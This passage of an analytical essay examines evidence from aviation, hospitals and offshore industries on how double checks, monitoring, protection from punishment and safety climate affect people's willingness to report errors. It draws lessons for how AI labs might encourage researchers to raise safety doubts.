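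Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses did only 36 of these checks (1%) independently. 92.5% were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer, for example because the first had read out the dose and asked her to confirm it. Primed checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors than incomplete checks or no check.

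The reviewer calculation predicts this when errors are highly correlated. A second nurse who hears "five millilitres, yes?" is likely to read the syringe as five millilitres, even if it holds a different amount.

When the policy did not require a double check, nurses still carried one out for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The nurses who volunteered for extra checks may already have been more careful, or may have had more time, so this result does not establish that people check properly when the decision is theirs. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, so a nurse on a busy ward has reason to hurry whatever her motivation.

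Defenders can fairly reply that the study provides little evidence about independent checks, because nurses rarely did them. A lab that wants a second opinion on a safety test would do better to give the second evaluator the raw results without the first evaluator's conclusion.

### Safety on paper

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the aircraft's safety case was the best opportunity to find the danger. BAE Systems wrote the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

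Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with about thirty years of service was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how much remained unresolved. QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly. The ministry's project team gave the task to a fairly junior person and did not supervise him closely enough.

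Three organisations took part in the approval, but they all shared the same assumption, so their errors were highly correlated. An AI lab could make the same mistake if its reviewers assumed that a new model must be safe because the last four were.

Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but he recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and writing them in-house. OpenAI's rule that a justification should include the conditions under which it might fail has a similar aim, since it makes the writer look for weaknesses. A report on one crash also cannot show how many others good safety cases have prevented.

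Rae, Provan and colleagues make a broader complaint in *Safety clutter* (2018), their term for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but do nothing to make the actual work safer. Clutter builds up when organisations duplicate a check, apply a rule to jobs that do not need it, or specify more detail than a task requires. Adding a form after an accident is easier than removing one, because nobody wants to have abolished a control just before something goes wrong. Scientists at US weapons laboratories have also complained about the burden of approvals.

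The argument persuasively explains how useless approvals accumulate, but it does not measure how many there are or how much harm they do. A control against a rare disaster can also seem useless for years. Before a lab drops a review that has never rejected anything, it could plant known faults and see whether the reviewers catch them.

### Doubts after the signature

These workplace studies measured deaths, complications and drug errors, or examined how people carried out approvals, but did not count the concerns that people volunteered. They provide decent evidence that an approval can become a formality, but very little evidence about whether approvals make people care less. A nurse who confirms a dose too quickly may still report a mistake as soon as she notices it. Crowding-out theory does not settle this either, since researchers could see a review as controlling or as helpful.

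A sign-off can reduce reporting without changing how much anyone cares. Under the earlier decision rule, with the light-monitoring values but no penalty for silence, a researcher stops reporting once she believes there is more than a 60% chance that someone else will catch the fault. If she believes that three reviewers together catch 99.2% of faults, she will leave it to them. But if each reviewer actually catches half and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, almost a third of the faults get past all three.

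A doubt is harder for a researcher to raise after the review than before it, because by then it implies that the reviewers approved something they should have stopped. A lab can make late doubts easier to raise by recording in advance what would reopen a decision. If the written approval of a model depends on the test questions being uncontaminated, a researcher who finds contamination only has to point out that the condition has failed.

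According to 日本時事新聞, any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publicly disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group makes the decision when staff disagree. This gives employees a recognised way to raise a problem after an incident. But the group can also review decisions at each stage of a model's life, so it might have to decide whether to publicise the failure of something it had cleared.

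In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its safety work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under terms described by one of them, Apollo Research, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Even so, an unlisted researcher who wants to tell the assessors that a test is invalid must first let her employer learn that she wants to talk, which could deter her however much she cares about the test.

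## How punishment and protection change error reporting

Airlines, air traffic control and hospitals depend on people admitting mistakes for which they could lose a licence or a job. Authorities in these fields have sometimes changed what happens to people who report. The resulting data count real reports made under a real threat of punishment, which the experiments and most of the office studies do not measure.

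### Who decides what was an honest mistake

In a just culture, somebody has to tell honest mistakes from reckless ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave that job to committees when it started its Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) in July 2008. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) describes the procedure. A controller who lets two aircraft get too close files a report online. Analysts remove her name and pass the report to a committee made up of an FAA manager, a representative of the controllers' union and an official from the FAA's air traffic oversight office, who must all agree on the outcome. Once they accept the report, the FAA cannot discipline her for the event, though the committee can recommend extra training.

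The committees reject reports of gross negligence and send suspected crimes, drug or alcohol use and deliberate falsification to other offices. Committee members told the auditors that gross negligence was one of the hardest terms to agree on. In 2012 the FAA and the union added a further test, whether the controller "knowingly introduced an unacceptable level of risk". An AI lab would have the same difficulty. An engineer who switches off a safeguard for an hour to finish a training run has knowingly introduced a risk, but her colleagues may disagree about whether the risk was unacceptable.

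Pilots and other aviation staff can also report to NASA, which has no power to punish them. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) traces the first American reporting system to December 1974, when a TWA airliner crashed on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. The FAA launched a programme the following April and had handed the reports over to NASA by August, expecting people to report more if a third party kept their reports anonymous.

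NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System offers only limited immunity. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- she broke the rule inadvertently
- the case involves no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years
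- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it

NASA stamps the part of the form that bears the pilot's name, sends it back to her and keeps no copy. This lets her, and only her, prove that she came forward, which she could not do through an ordinary anonymous channel. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those on with the names attached. The FAA can still act on what it learns from other sources, so a pilot who thinks somebody noticed her mistake has a strong reason to file.

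### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

Danish pilots used to send reports to the civil aviation regulator with no guarantee against publication or prosecution. In 1997 a freedom-of-information request forced the regulator to disclose the contents of some reports. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen, who was a director there. Airlines complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the regulator supplementary information.

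This drop in reports is some of the clearest evidence of a chilling effect. Pilots had no obvious reason to care less about safety in 1998 than in 1996, but they had just learned that their reports could appear in a newspaper. Airlines may have caused part of the drop, though, by telling staff to stop reporting or by withholding reports themselves.

Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. The new system made reporting compulsory and barred prosecutors from using a person's report against them. It also made it a punishable offence for the authorities to disclose reports, as *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains. Denmark's official paper, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), shows that flight reports rose by more than 75% in the first two years compared with the old system. The regulator received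 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about a quarter of them from air traffic control, including many of a type that nobody had reported before. The increase lasted, with the total reaching 20,722 by March 2007, or about 3,700 a year.

The 75% rise is weaker evidence for protection than it seems, because reporting became compulsory at the same time and some people may have reported because they had to. Also, if the regulator compared the new figures to years that had as few reports as 1998, a 75% rise would have brought flight reports back to only about 88% of their 1996 level (0.5 × 1.75). The law may mainly have reversed the drop in reporting that disclosure caused.

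The duty to report probably explains less of the rise than protection does, because it is hard to enforce when nobody else saw the event. For an AI company, the fall in 1998 may be the more useful finding. Reports fell when it turned out that people outside the regulator could read them, even though the regulator had not punished anyone or started watching pilots more closely.

### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

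Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* describes a drug error in December 2017 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Vaught, a nurse, went to a drug cabinet for a sedative called Versed. She typed "VE" and did not find the drug, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name. She overrode the cabinet, searched for "VE" again and took out vecuronium, a powerful paralytic, and the patient died.

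Vaught reported the error immediately. The hospital dismissed her eight days later, and on 25 March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation.

Accounts differ on whether this was an honest mistake. Her attorney said in Fortune (2022) that nurses at the hospital overrode the cabinets fairly often at the time. The district attorney's office said in a statement quoted by Reporting Texas (2022) that she had ignored her training and failed to follow safety protocols. A hospital's promises about honest mistakes cannot bind a prosecutor.

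Four days after the verdict, the critical-care nurses' association AACN (2022) predicted that timely and honest reporting would suffer. Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses at an academic hospital between May and July 2022. The nurses thought that others might now hide errors, play them down or blame someone else. Some said that managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had not reported them. The interviews are good evidence about what nurses feared, but the sample was small and partly recruited through other participants, and the study did not count how many errors the nurses reported.

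Pennsylvania, which runs one of the world's largest databases of hospital errors, does have counts. *Patient safety trends in 2021* (Kepner and Jones, 2022) analysed 288,882 reports from the year before the verdict. *Patient safety trends in 2022* (2023) gives 256,679 for the year of the verdict, a fall of 11%. The number recovered to 287,997 the year after, according to *Patient safety trends in 2023* (2024).

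The figures make a large and lasting effect in Pennsylvania unlikely, but they cannot rule out a short one. Reports did not stay low, even though Vaught's conviction stood. The 2022 dip may still reflect fear of punishment, since reports of less harmful incidents fell while reports of serious events rose, and a frightened nurse can hide a near miss more easily than a death. That explanation is weaker because Pennsylvania hospitals must report by law, Vaught's trial took place in another state, and nearly a quarter of the year had passed before the verdict.

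Two hospital systems, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, told Becker's Hospital Review that staff reported more errors in the year after the verdict. Hackensack had made its reporting software easier to use, begun to reward "good catches", and seen the burden of COVID-19 ease. Cleveland Clinic credited the increase to its safety strategy and just-culture policy. Any of these factors could have hidden a drop in reporting caused by fear.

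Fear can also make people report more. The review *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety* found that some nurses responded to the threat of lawsuits by reporting and documenting more errors to protect themselves. Agency theory predicts this response for errors that will probably come to light anyway. But the review also found that hospitals with a culture of blame generally had poor reporting.

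In March 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from criminal liability for unintentional errors. The law may ease nurses' fear of prosecution, but it does not stop employers from firing them, as Vaught's employer did long before her trial.

### Why better hospital units recorded more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with good leadership and teamwork to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, medical investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 staff members, and 159 replied.

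The units with better leadership had more recorded errors. The correlation between the error rate and how well the nurse manager coached her staff was 0.74, and other measures of leadership and teamwork gave almost the same figure. Another researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes, and this ranking largely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial".

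Differences in the share of errors that units report could explain this. If one unit makes 30 errors and reports 20, while another makes 50 and reports 5, the safer unit will appear to make four times as many errors.

Edmondson could partly check whether the better-led units were just more careless. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that came to light only because someone volunteered them, but only 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that investigators also found in the charts. If good managers had produced more errors, the correlation for errors found in the charts should have been stronger. This supports the view that openness explains the pattern, but with eight units the gap could easily be chance. Edmondson also stressed that she could not separate errors made from errors detected with her data.

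The differences arose between units in the same hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson attributes them to small work groups and individual managers rather than the culture of the whole organisation. A lab with an excellent company-wide policy could therefore have one evaluation team that reports everything and another that reports almost nothing.

Patient-safety officials now often welcome a rising number of reports. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania's patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024* describes one official who called the increase gratifying and linked healthy reporting to a culture that puts safety first. But whether reporting appears to be rising can depend on the measure. In 2025 the state's count rose another 3.6%, to 326,672, while the preliminary hospital rate fell slightly, to 32.0 reports per 1,000 patient days (Patient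 Safety Authority, 2026). Neither figure shows what share of errors was reported, because neither includes unreported errors.

Danish figures show how the number of recorded errors can rise and then fall while safety is improving. In autumn 2002 the regulator ran a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. Recorded incursions involving private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. Christensen treats this as gradual improvement. The campaign may first have taught pilots to recognise and report incursions, and then to avoid them. The fall could also have happened because pilots grew tired of reporting, but this is less likely because the total number of reports of all kinds held up.

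### Flight recorders that managers cannot use to punish

Airline pilots work under constant recording. In flight-data monitoring, which US airlines call Flight Operational Quality Assurance, software searches the data from ordinary flights for events such as an approach that was too steep or too fast. In a typical programme, analysts see what the aircraft did but not who was flying it. Only a gatekeeper, usually a member of the pilots' union, can look up the crew and may phone the captain to ask what happened. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

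The gatekeeper's phone call matters because the data may show a steep approach without showing that a controller changed the runway at the last minute. An AI company could divide the work the same way. Software could flag that a researcher skipped a safety test, and someone outside her chain of management could ask her why.

### Automatic detection in air traffic control

Controllers also work under close observation. The FAA can replay radar and voice recordings of an incident. Its high-altitude centres, which handle aircraft above about 17,000 feet, have long had software that detects when aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The FAA installed a newer detection system at airports and the approach facilities around them while it was introducing protected reporting.

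Recorded errors by controllers rose by 53% between fiscal years 2009 and 2010. The FAA said that this was mostly because controllers and software were reporting more. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) disputed this. Errors had also risen at the high-altitude centres, where detection was already automatic. And 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California that had counted as normal until officials withdrew a waiver. The inspector general's figures allow a direct comparison:

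| Recorded errors | 2009 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1,234 | 1,887 | +53% |
| High-altitude centres | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| All other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | +59% |
| All other facilities, without the 147 landings | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |

If extra reporting had caused most of the rise, recorded errors should have risen much more where the FAA had previously relied on people to report them than elsewhere. Excluding the reclassified landings, they rose 42% there and 39% elsewhere. The most dangerous category also grew, from 37 errors in 2009 to 55 in 2011. A manager who had read Edmondson and took the higher count as a sign of openness would probably have missed a real decline in safety.

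The confidential reports are better evidence that controllers kept volunteering information. The FAA had received more than 41,000 by the end of 2011. About half of the reports of specific events described events missing from its official database, including 5,279 reports in fiscal year 2011. The auditors checked a sample of 70 and found four in which the controller had already discussed the event with a supervisor, so supervisors already knew about some of the 5,279. Even so, the FAA probably learned of thousands of events that year only because someone reported them.

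Some of these controllers may have wanted immunity more than safety. But about 13,000 of the 41,000 reports did not concern specific events. Most of those were probably about faulty equipment, confusing procedures and similar problems, where the controller usually had made no mistake that needed immunity. When the FAA introduced new software for its high-altitude centres, some controllers filed dozens of reports about it, which they would hardly have done if they had lost interest in safety. The FAA said these reports were invaluable in finding programming faults.

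In voluntary reports, controllers could also explain things that recordings could not show. Controllers in Chicago reported confusion over the phrase "full length" for a runway that construction had shortened, and the FAA changed its instructions nationwide. From May 2011 the form included a question about fatigue, which radar cannot detect. The FAA's official investigations were often less informative. In half of them, the FAA gave the cause of the error as "inappropriate use of displayed data", which leaves open whether the controller was tired, badly trained or distracted.

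This is the best evidence that close monitoring and voluntary reporting can coexist, but the FAA did not randomly assign protection or detection, so nobody knows how many reports it would have received without the software. Controllers at the monitored facilities were also heavily recorded but much less closely scrutinized, because much of the newer software's output went unread. Staff investigated an alert only if the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. The FAA had 16 people to review the data and estimated that covering every facility would add 600 to 900 cases a day.

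Under the earlier decision rule, a researcher with very good detection software and no penalty for silence stays quiet, because the case for silence scores 8 and the case for reporting scores 7. If protection cuts the chance that someone uses her report against her from 10% to 2%, the case for silence falls to 4 and she reports, even though monitoring has not changed. The FAA's experience is consistent with this result but cannot confirm the numbers.

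The older system also failed, even though it involved little monitoring. Before the new software, nearly 300 airport and approach facilities relied entirely on staff to report their own errors. At the Dallas/Fort Worth approach facility, managers failed to investigate errors properly for seven years, and later deliberately recorded controllers' errors as pilots' mistakes or as non-events to keep the total down. In January 2012, the FAA moved investigations from local facilities to three regional offices. An AI company has a similar reason to keep incident records away from a team lead whose promotion depends on having few incidents.

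### Does protection shelter poor performers?

The inspector general thought controllers and managers might come to see the programme as an amnesty. By December 2011 the committees had rejected only 8 of more than 28,000 event reports under the gross negligence clause. They had accepted reports about controllers who fell asleep, watched a video player on duty or refused to take over aircraft promptly, and those controllers escaped discipline. Six employees had each filed more than 100 reports, and no automatic flag alerted the committees to repeat reporters.

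The committees also rarely recommended training, doing so in only 108 of about 8,500 cases in 2011. In one case, a trainee let a small plane and a Boeing 737 get seriously close, and the facility's managers asked for more training. The committee refused because the trainee had no history of poor performance. That refusal is hard to defend, since the trainee had been certified in that position for only eight days.

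The FAA replied that people learn from working out what went wrong and writing it down, and that research did not support the idea that controllers err mainly because they lack training. It said the committee found mitigating circumstances in the case of the sleeping controller, and that the FAA then fixed several wider problems. It also pointed out that people who file many reports may simply notice many hazards. *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety*, from the controllers' union NATCA, disputed several of the criticisms but welcomed the inspector general's testimony that non-punitive systems strongly encourage reporting.

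The objection is much stronger for events that managers already know about. When software has already caught a controller's error, protecting her means that her employer gives up a penalty it could have imposed. The employer gives up almost nothing when she reports an error that nobody else noticed, because without the report it would have had no grounds for discipline. The FAA's programme covered both kinds of event, and about 3,200 of the 2011 reports concerned known events.

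Deadlines can discourage people from waiting to report an error until someone else notices it. Air traffic controllers were supposed to report certain known events within 24 hours, but managers told the committees to overlook late reports so that staff would accept the programme. A controller could therefore wait until someone noticed an error before reporting it, which gave her a reason to keep unnoticed errors to herself. NASA's rules deal with this better, because a pilot must report within ten days to have the penalty waived. She loses the waiver if the FAA has found her in violation in the past five years, and the violation may stay on her record even if the penalty is waived.

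Secrecy also caused problems. The committees did not contact facilities about events they thought managers had not noticed, so nobody checked whether those reports were accurate. One manager asked for information on his own facility's errors and received a version without times or working positions, which he could not use. Some managers wrongly believed that they could not discuss an event with a controller once she had reported it. The airline programme on which the FAA had modelled ATSAP had similar problems. AIN's *FAA-Industry Safety Program Needs Work, DOT Says* (2009) reports that the inspector general found that year that the FAA was not getting the full benefit of the airline programme.

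The inspector general also wanted to exclude accidents from protected reporting, since investigators would examine every accident anyway and controllers should be candid with them. The FAA refused, arguing that people might be more accurate and candid in a protected report. Both positions are reasonable, but the FAA's argument matters more for an AI lab, which has no equivalent of federal crash investigators to reconstruct what happened if its researchers won't talk.

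### What a private AI company lacks

These schemes work partly because the employer cannot withdraw the protection by itself. An AI company that copied the reporting form would still lack much of what stands behind it:

| | NASA's system | Controllers' programme | Danish law | AI company acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | A separate agency | Analysts, then a three-member committee | The aviation regulator | The company's own staff |
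| What secures the promise | Federal regulation and an agreement between agencies | An agreement with the union | An act of parliament | Company policy |
| Who decides whether an act qualifies | The FAA, under published conditions | Management, union and oversight office together | The law | Management |
| Main exclusions | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations | Gross negligence, crimes, drugs and alcohol, falsification | Accidents and serious incidents | Whatever the company chooses |

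For AI researchers, the lack of a union agreement may matter most. The FAA could not discipline a controller over an accepted report or release ATSAP data without the union's consent. Few AI researchers have a union, so a manager who regrets promising protection can change the promise or decide that a particular case isn't covered. Whistleblower laws protect some AI staff against retaliation, but they do not give colleagues a vote on whether an error was an honest mistake.

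An independent recipient is easier to arrange in principle. A company could pay an outside body to receive reports, remove names and return receipts, as NASA does. But that body would depend on the company for income, whereas NASA does not depend on the airlines. Reports about models may also contain trade secrets, so a researcher who sends one outside the company could face the accusation of leaking that she fears. The company would have to state in writing that such a report does not count as a leak. Even then, it could not promise that the law would never force it to hand reports over, as the Danish regulator discovered in 1997. Removing names would also protect members of a small evaluation team less well than it protects controllers, who number in the thousands.

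Finally, aviation has agreed definitions of many errors. If the rules require three miles between two aircraft and the radar shows two, everyone can accept that something went wrong before they argue about who was to blame. Doubts about an AI safety test can seldom be checked against such a clear standard. A lab could still protect people who report honest doubts that turn out to be mistaken, and it would need to, because it has no comparable way to tell which doubts are justified.

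## What safety surveys in high-hazard industries show

Psychologists who study building sites, chemical plants and oil platforms ask workers directly about their motives, their supervisors and their willingness to speak up, because they cannot tell from a fall in accident reports whether workers have become afraid or stopped caring.

### What the questionnaires ask

Most of these surveys measure *safety climate*, the view that a workforce shares of how much its employer cares about safety. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (2026), asks oil and gas workers to rate 39 statements about health, safety and the environment. Curcuruto and Griffin (2023), in *Upward safety communication in the workplace*, asked staff at an Italian chemical plant about their supervisors and about speaking up. Questions about safety compliance usually ask whether people follow the required procedures. Some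 of the other questions in these two surveys were:

| What the question measures | Sample question or statement | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate | "Risk-filled operations are always carefully planned before they are started" | Havtil |
| Pressure against reporting | Whether the worker feels pressure not to report incidents that may "mess up the statistics" | Havtil |
| Monitoring by a supervisor | "frequently checks to see if we are all obeying the safety rules" | Curcuruto and Griffin |
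| Encouragement by a supervisor | "discusses with us how to improve safety in our work" | Curcuruto and Griffin |
| Safety participation | How likely the worker is to raise safety concerns in planning sessions | Curcuruto and Griffin |

Fayaz and Ghosh (2026), in *The Role of Motivation in Promoting Safety in Construction Projects*, asked 383 construction workers in one US state for their main reason for following safety practices. Preventing accidents came first (37%), followed by moral obligation (21%) and encouragement from management (13%). Fayaz and Ghosh counted accident prevention as "negative" motivation, meaning fear of a bad outcome, and concluded that only about a quarter of the workers were intrinsically motivated.

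But a worker who wants to prevent accidents may not want anyone to get hurt, which is intrinsic safety motivation. The intrinsic share would be 58% if all the accident-prevention answers meant this, and 21% if none did and only moral obligation counted. An AI lab surveying its own staff would have the same problem, because a researcher who fears being blamed for a bad test and one who worries about the model's users could both tick "preventing harm".

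Workers with higher safety motivation tended to rate the safety climate higher, with a correlation of 0.47. The link was strongest for leadership and communication (0.51) and weak for safety rewards (0.11). Because workers were surveyed only once, the data can't establish whether a good climate motivates workers or motivated workers rate the climate more favorably.

### Motivation and speaking up

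One study followed hospital staff over several years, which gives better evidence about the order of events. In work groups that rated their safety climate highly, members' own safety motivation tended to improve afterwards. More motivated staff later reported safer behaviour, and groups whose behaviour improved went on to have fewer accidents. The study did not examine monitoring, but its results suggest that a control that lowered motivation would eventually make the work less safe. Accidents can also affect safety climate. In other research, injuries predicted a workplace's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries, so a lab's poor climate score may just reflect recent accidents.

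Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that safe behaviour was most strongly linked to safety knowledge and safety motivation, with safety climate close behind. Accidents and injuries were most strongly linked to the safety climate of the work group. "Safe behaviour" in such studies covers much more than reporting, and much of it is compliance.

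In *Transformational leadership, intrinsic motivation and trust*, Conchie (2013) surveyed British construction workers and looked at speaking up separately from helping coworkers. The survey concerned transformational leadership, in which a supervisor inspires people to care about safety instead of only enforcing rules. Such supervisors seemed to get workers to speak up partly by strengthening their intrinsic motivation, but this depended on how much the workers trusted them. Intrinsic motivation did not explain why workers with such supervisors helped one another.

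A likely reason is that colleagues welcome help but often resent being challenged, so challenging them takes a stronger motive. If so, monitoring that weakened researchers' own motivation might reduce safety reports without making the researchers less helpful. The meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues found that monitored workers were about as helpful as others, but that finding would then be less reassuring about reporting than it seems.

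Two studies that surveyed supervisors and employees in pairs also examined trust. Conchie and Donald (2009) studied 139 pairs in British construction and found that inspiring supervisors had a significant effect on employees' voluntary safety behaviour when trust was high or moderate. Conchie, Taylor and Donald (2012) studied 150 pairs in the British oil industry. Employees who felt a personal bond of trust with their supervisors were more willing to confide in them, and this willingness helped to explain why they spoke up. A control that damages trust could therefore reduce reports even from people who care about safety as much as before. None of the three studies tested whether monitoring damages trust.

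### Supervisors who check and supervisors who encourage

Griffin and Hu (2013), in *How leaders differentially motivate safety compliance and safety participation*, found that staff complied more with safety rules when their supervisors monitored safety, and did more voluntary safety work when their supervisors inspired them. The link between monitoring and voluntary work depended on how much the supervisor also encouraged people to learn about safety. A team lead who checks the logs and then asks what everyone can learn from a failed test may get a better response than one who only checks.

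Curcuruto and Griffin divided speaking up into three kinds. An AI researcher might suggest a better safety test, raise a concern that test questions have leaked into the training data, or object that a colleague skipped a required test. At the chemical plant, 192 of about 250 workers answered, from 24 teams. Supervisors who checked a lot also tended to encourage a lot (a correlation of 0.46), so the raw correlations for monitoring partly reflect encouragement. The last column below removes that overlap. For raising concerns, for example, the calculation is

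(0.18 − 0.35 × 0.46) / (1 − 0.46²) ≈ 0.02

| Kind of speaking up | Correlation with encouragement | Correlation with monitoring | Monitoring, with encouragement held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting improvements | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Raising concerns about hazards | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Objecting to broken rules | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Workers whose supervisors checked more were more willing to object when a colleague broke a rule, but they were about as likely as other workers to raise concerns or suggest improvements. With 192 people, the margin of error is about ±0.15, so monitoring could still have a modest effect in either direction. If the pattern held at an AI lab, closer supervision would lead to more reports of skipped tests but not more concerns about whether the tests were any good.

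The same workers rated both their supervisor and themselves, and someone who likes his boss and his job may give high marks to everything. Curcuruto and Griffin partly checked for this by asking the 24 team leaders how much their teams spoke up. The leaders' ratings correlated with the teams' own at 0.40 to 0.47, so the workers' answers reflected something other people could see. But the workers were estimating how likely they would be to speak up, and people tend to be more generous in imagined choices than in real ones. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since a supervisor who hears about broken rules has good reason to check more often.

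A bigger problem for anyone applying these results to AI companies is that none of the four statements used to measure "monitoring" describes what an insider-risk analyst does when searching a researcher's messages for signs of a leak. One of the statements was that the supervisor refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule. A supervisor who scores highly defends safety against a deadline, in front of the people he supervises.

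The same caution applies to *Safety leadership* (Clarke, 2012), a meta-analysis that linked safer behaviour both to inspiring leaders and to "transactional" ones, who watch for mistakes and correct them. These surveys are fairly good evidence that strict supervisors do not silence people, but they provide very little evidence about covert or company-wide surveillance.

### Enforcement and unreported accidents

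Washington State University's *Accident under-reporting and safety climate* explains that injuries can be missing from official figures because an employee did not tell the employer, or because the employer did not tell the authorities. The managers at Dallas/Fort Worth who recorded controllers' errors as non-events were an example of the second. The psychologist Tahira Probst has mostly studied the first, by asking workers in anonymous surveys about accidents they did not report.

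Probst and Estrada (2010) found that under-reporting of accidents was worse where supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently. If enforcement mainly frightened people, workers with strict supervisors would be expected to hide more accidents. Probst (2015), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations and found that employees left fewer accidents unreported when their supervisors enforced safety practices more. Supervisors' enforcement made less difference in organisations with a good safety climate.

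Workers at a company that clearly cares about safety may report accidents whoever their supervisor is, while at other companies a strict supervisor may be the only sign that anyone wants to know about them. This would fit Edmondson's view that openness in hospitals depends on individual managers. Another possible explanation, from agency theory, is that workers report accidents to a strict supervisor because they expect the supervisor to find out anyway.

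Consistency in enforcing rules may matter as much as strictness. If an AI lab overlooks most breaches of its confidentiality rules but dismisses an outspoken researcher for one, her colleagues could reasonably conclude that criticism gets people dismissed.

Probst's results apply only partly to AI research. Unlike a researcher who doubts a safety test, an injured worker knows that something is wrong. Reporting the accident may also get a dangerous machine repaired before it hurts him again.

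### Speaking up and staying silent

UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes research in which how much people spoke up was only weakly related to how much they held back. People speak up when they expect it to make a difference, which researchers call *perceived impact*. They stay silent when they expect to suffer for speaking, which is a matter of psychological safety.

Suppose one researcher notices fifteen problems in a year, reports ten and keeps five to herself because they would embarrass her manager. Her colleague notices one problem and reports it. Her reporting ratio is 67% and his is 100%, but a survey that measured only how often people raise concerns would make her look more open than him.

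Monitoring could lower perceived impact if researchers leave it to the software to catch faults. It could also lower psychological safety if they expect a manager to go through their logs after an awkward report. A promise of no retaliation would help only with psychological safety. To restore perceived impact, managers have to tell researchers what happened to their reports, including why some were rejected.

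UNC Executive Development also reports that managers often avoid asking for ideas because they have no power to act on them, rather than because they feel threatened by criticism. A team lead who cannot move a launch date has little reason to ask his evaluators whether the tests are ready. The evaluators might raise more doubts if he were given the authority to delay the launch than if he were trained to listen better.

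### Norway's survey of offshore workers

Havtil has surveyed workers on Norway's offshore installations every other year since 2001, so its survey is one of the few that can show change over decades. Participation is voluntary and anonymous, according to Havtil's *RNNP survey questionnaire*. In autumn 2025, 6,349 people took part, or about 26% of the workforce measured by hours worked.

Workers felt less pressure in 2025 than in 2023 to keep quiet about incidents, and less from colleagues over safety judgements. They were also more positive about their influence on decisions that matter to their work, and about the help and feedback they got from supervisors. Conditions for speaking up therefore seem to have improved, with less fear and a greater sense of impact. But workers were less confident than before that risky operations are always carefully planned.

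The improvement was modest. Havtil's summary gives the number of statements with better ratings as 14, 13 or 6 out of 39, depending on the page, but most ratings did not change on any of these counts. Several of the broader safety scores fell in 2021 and returned to roughly their 2019 level by 2023, where most of them stayed.

Part of the change may come from who answered. Most of the improvement was on mobile facilities such as drilling rigs, where 13 statements got better ratings, compared with three on production facilities. Working hours grew by about 17% in a year on mobile facilities and 5% on production facilities, and rig workers made up a larger share of respondents. Rig workers also tend to give more positive answers, according to Havtil's press release. The average would therefore have risen a little even if no one's views had changed. An AI company that hires quickly would face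 the same problem, because newcomers who have not yet had a report ignored could raise its scores.

Better scores do not always mean smaller hazards either. More than 40% of workers said inadequate maintenance had made safety worse. This was the worst-rated statement in the survey, though the answers had improved since 2023. Yet the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations, measured in hours, nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The engineers' union NITO reported that trade unions also saw growing pressure in their relations with employers.

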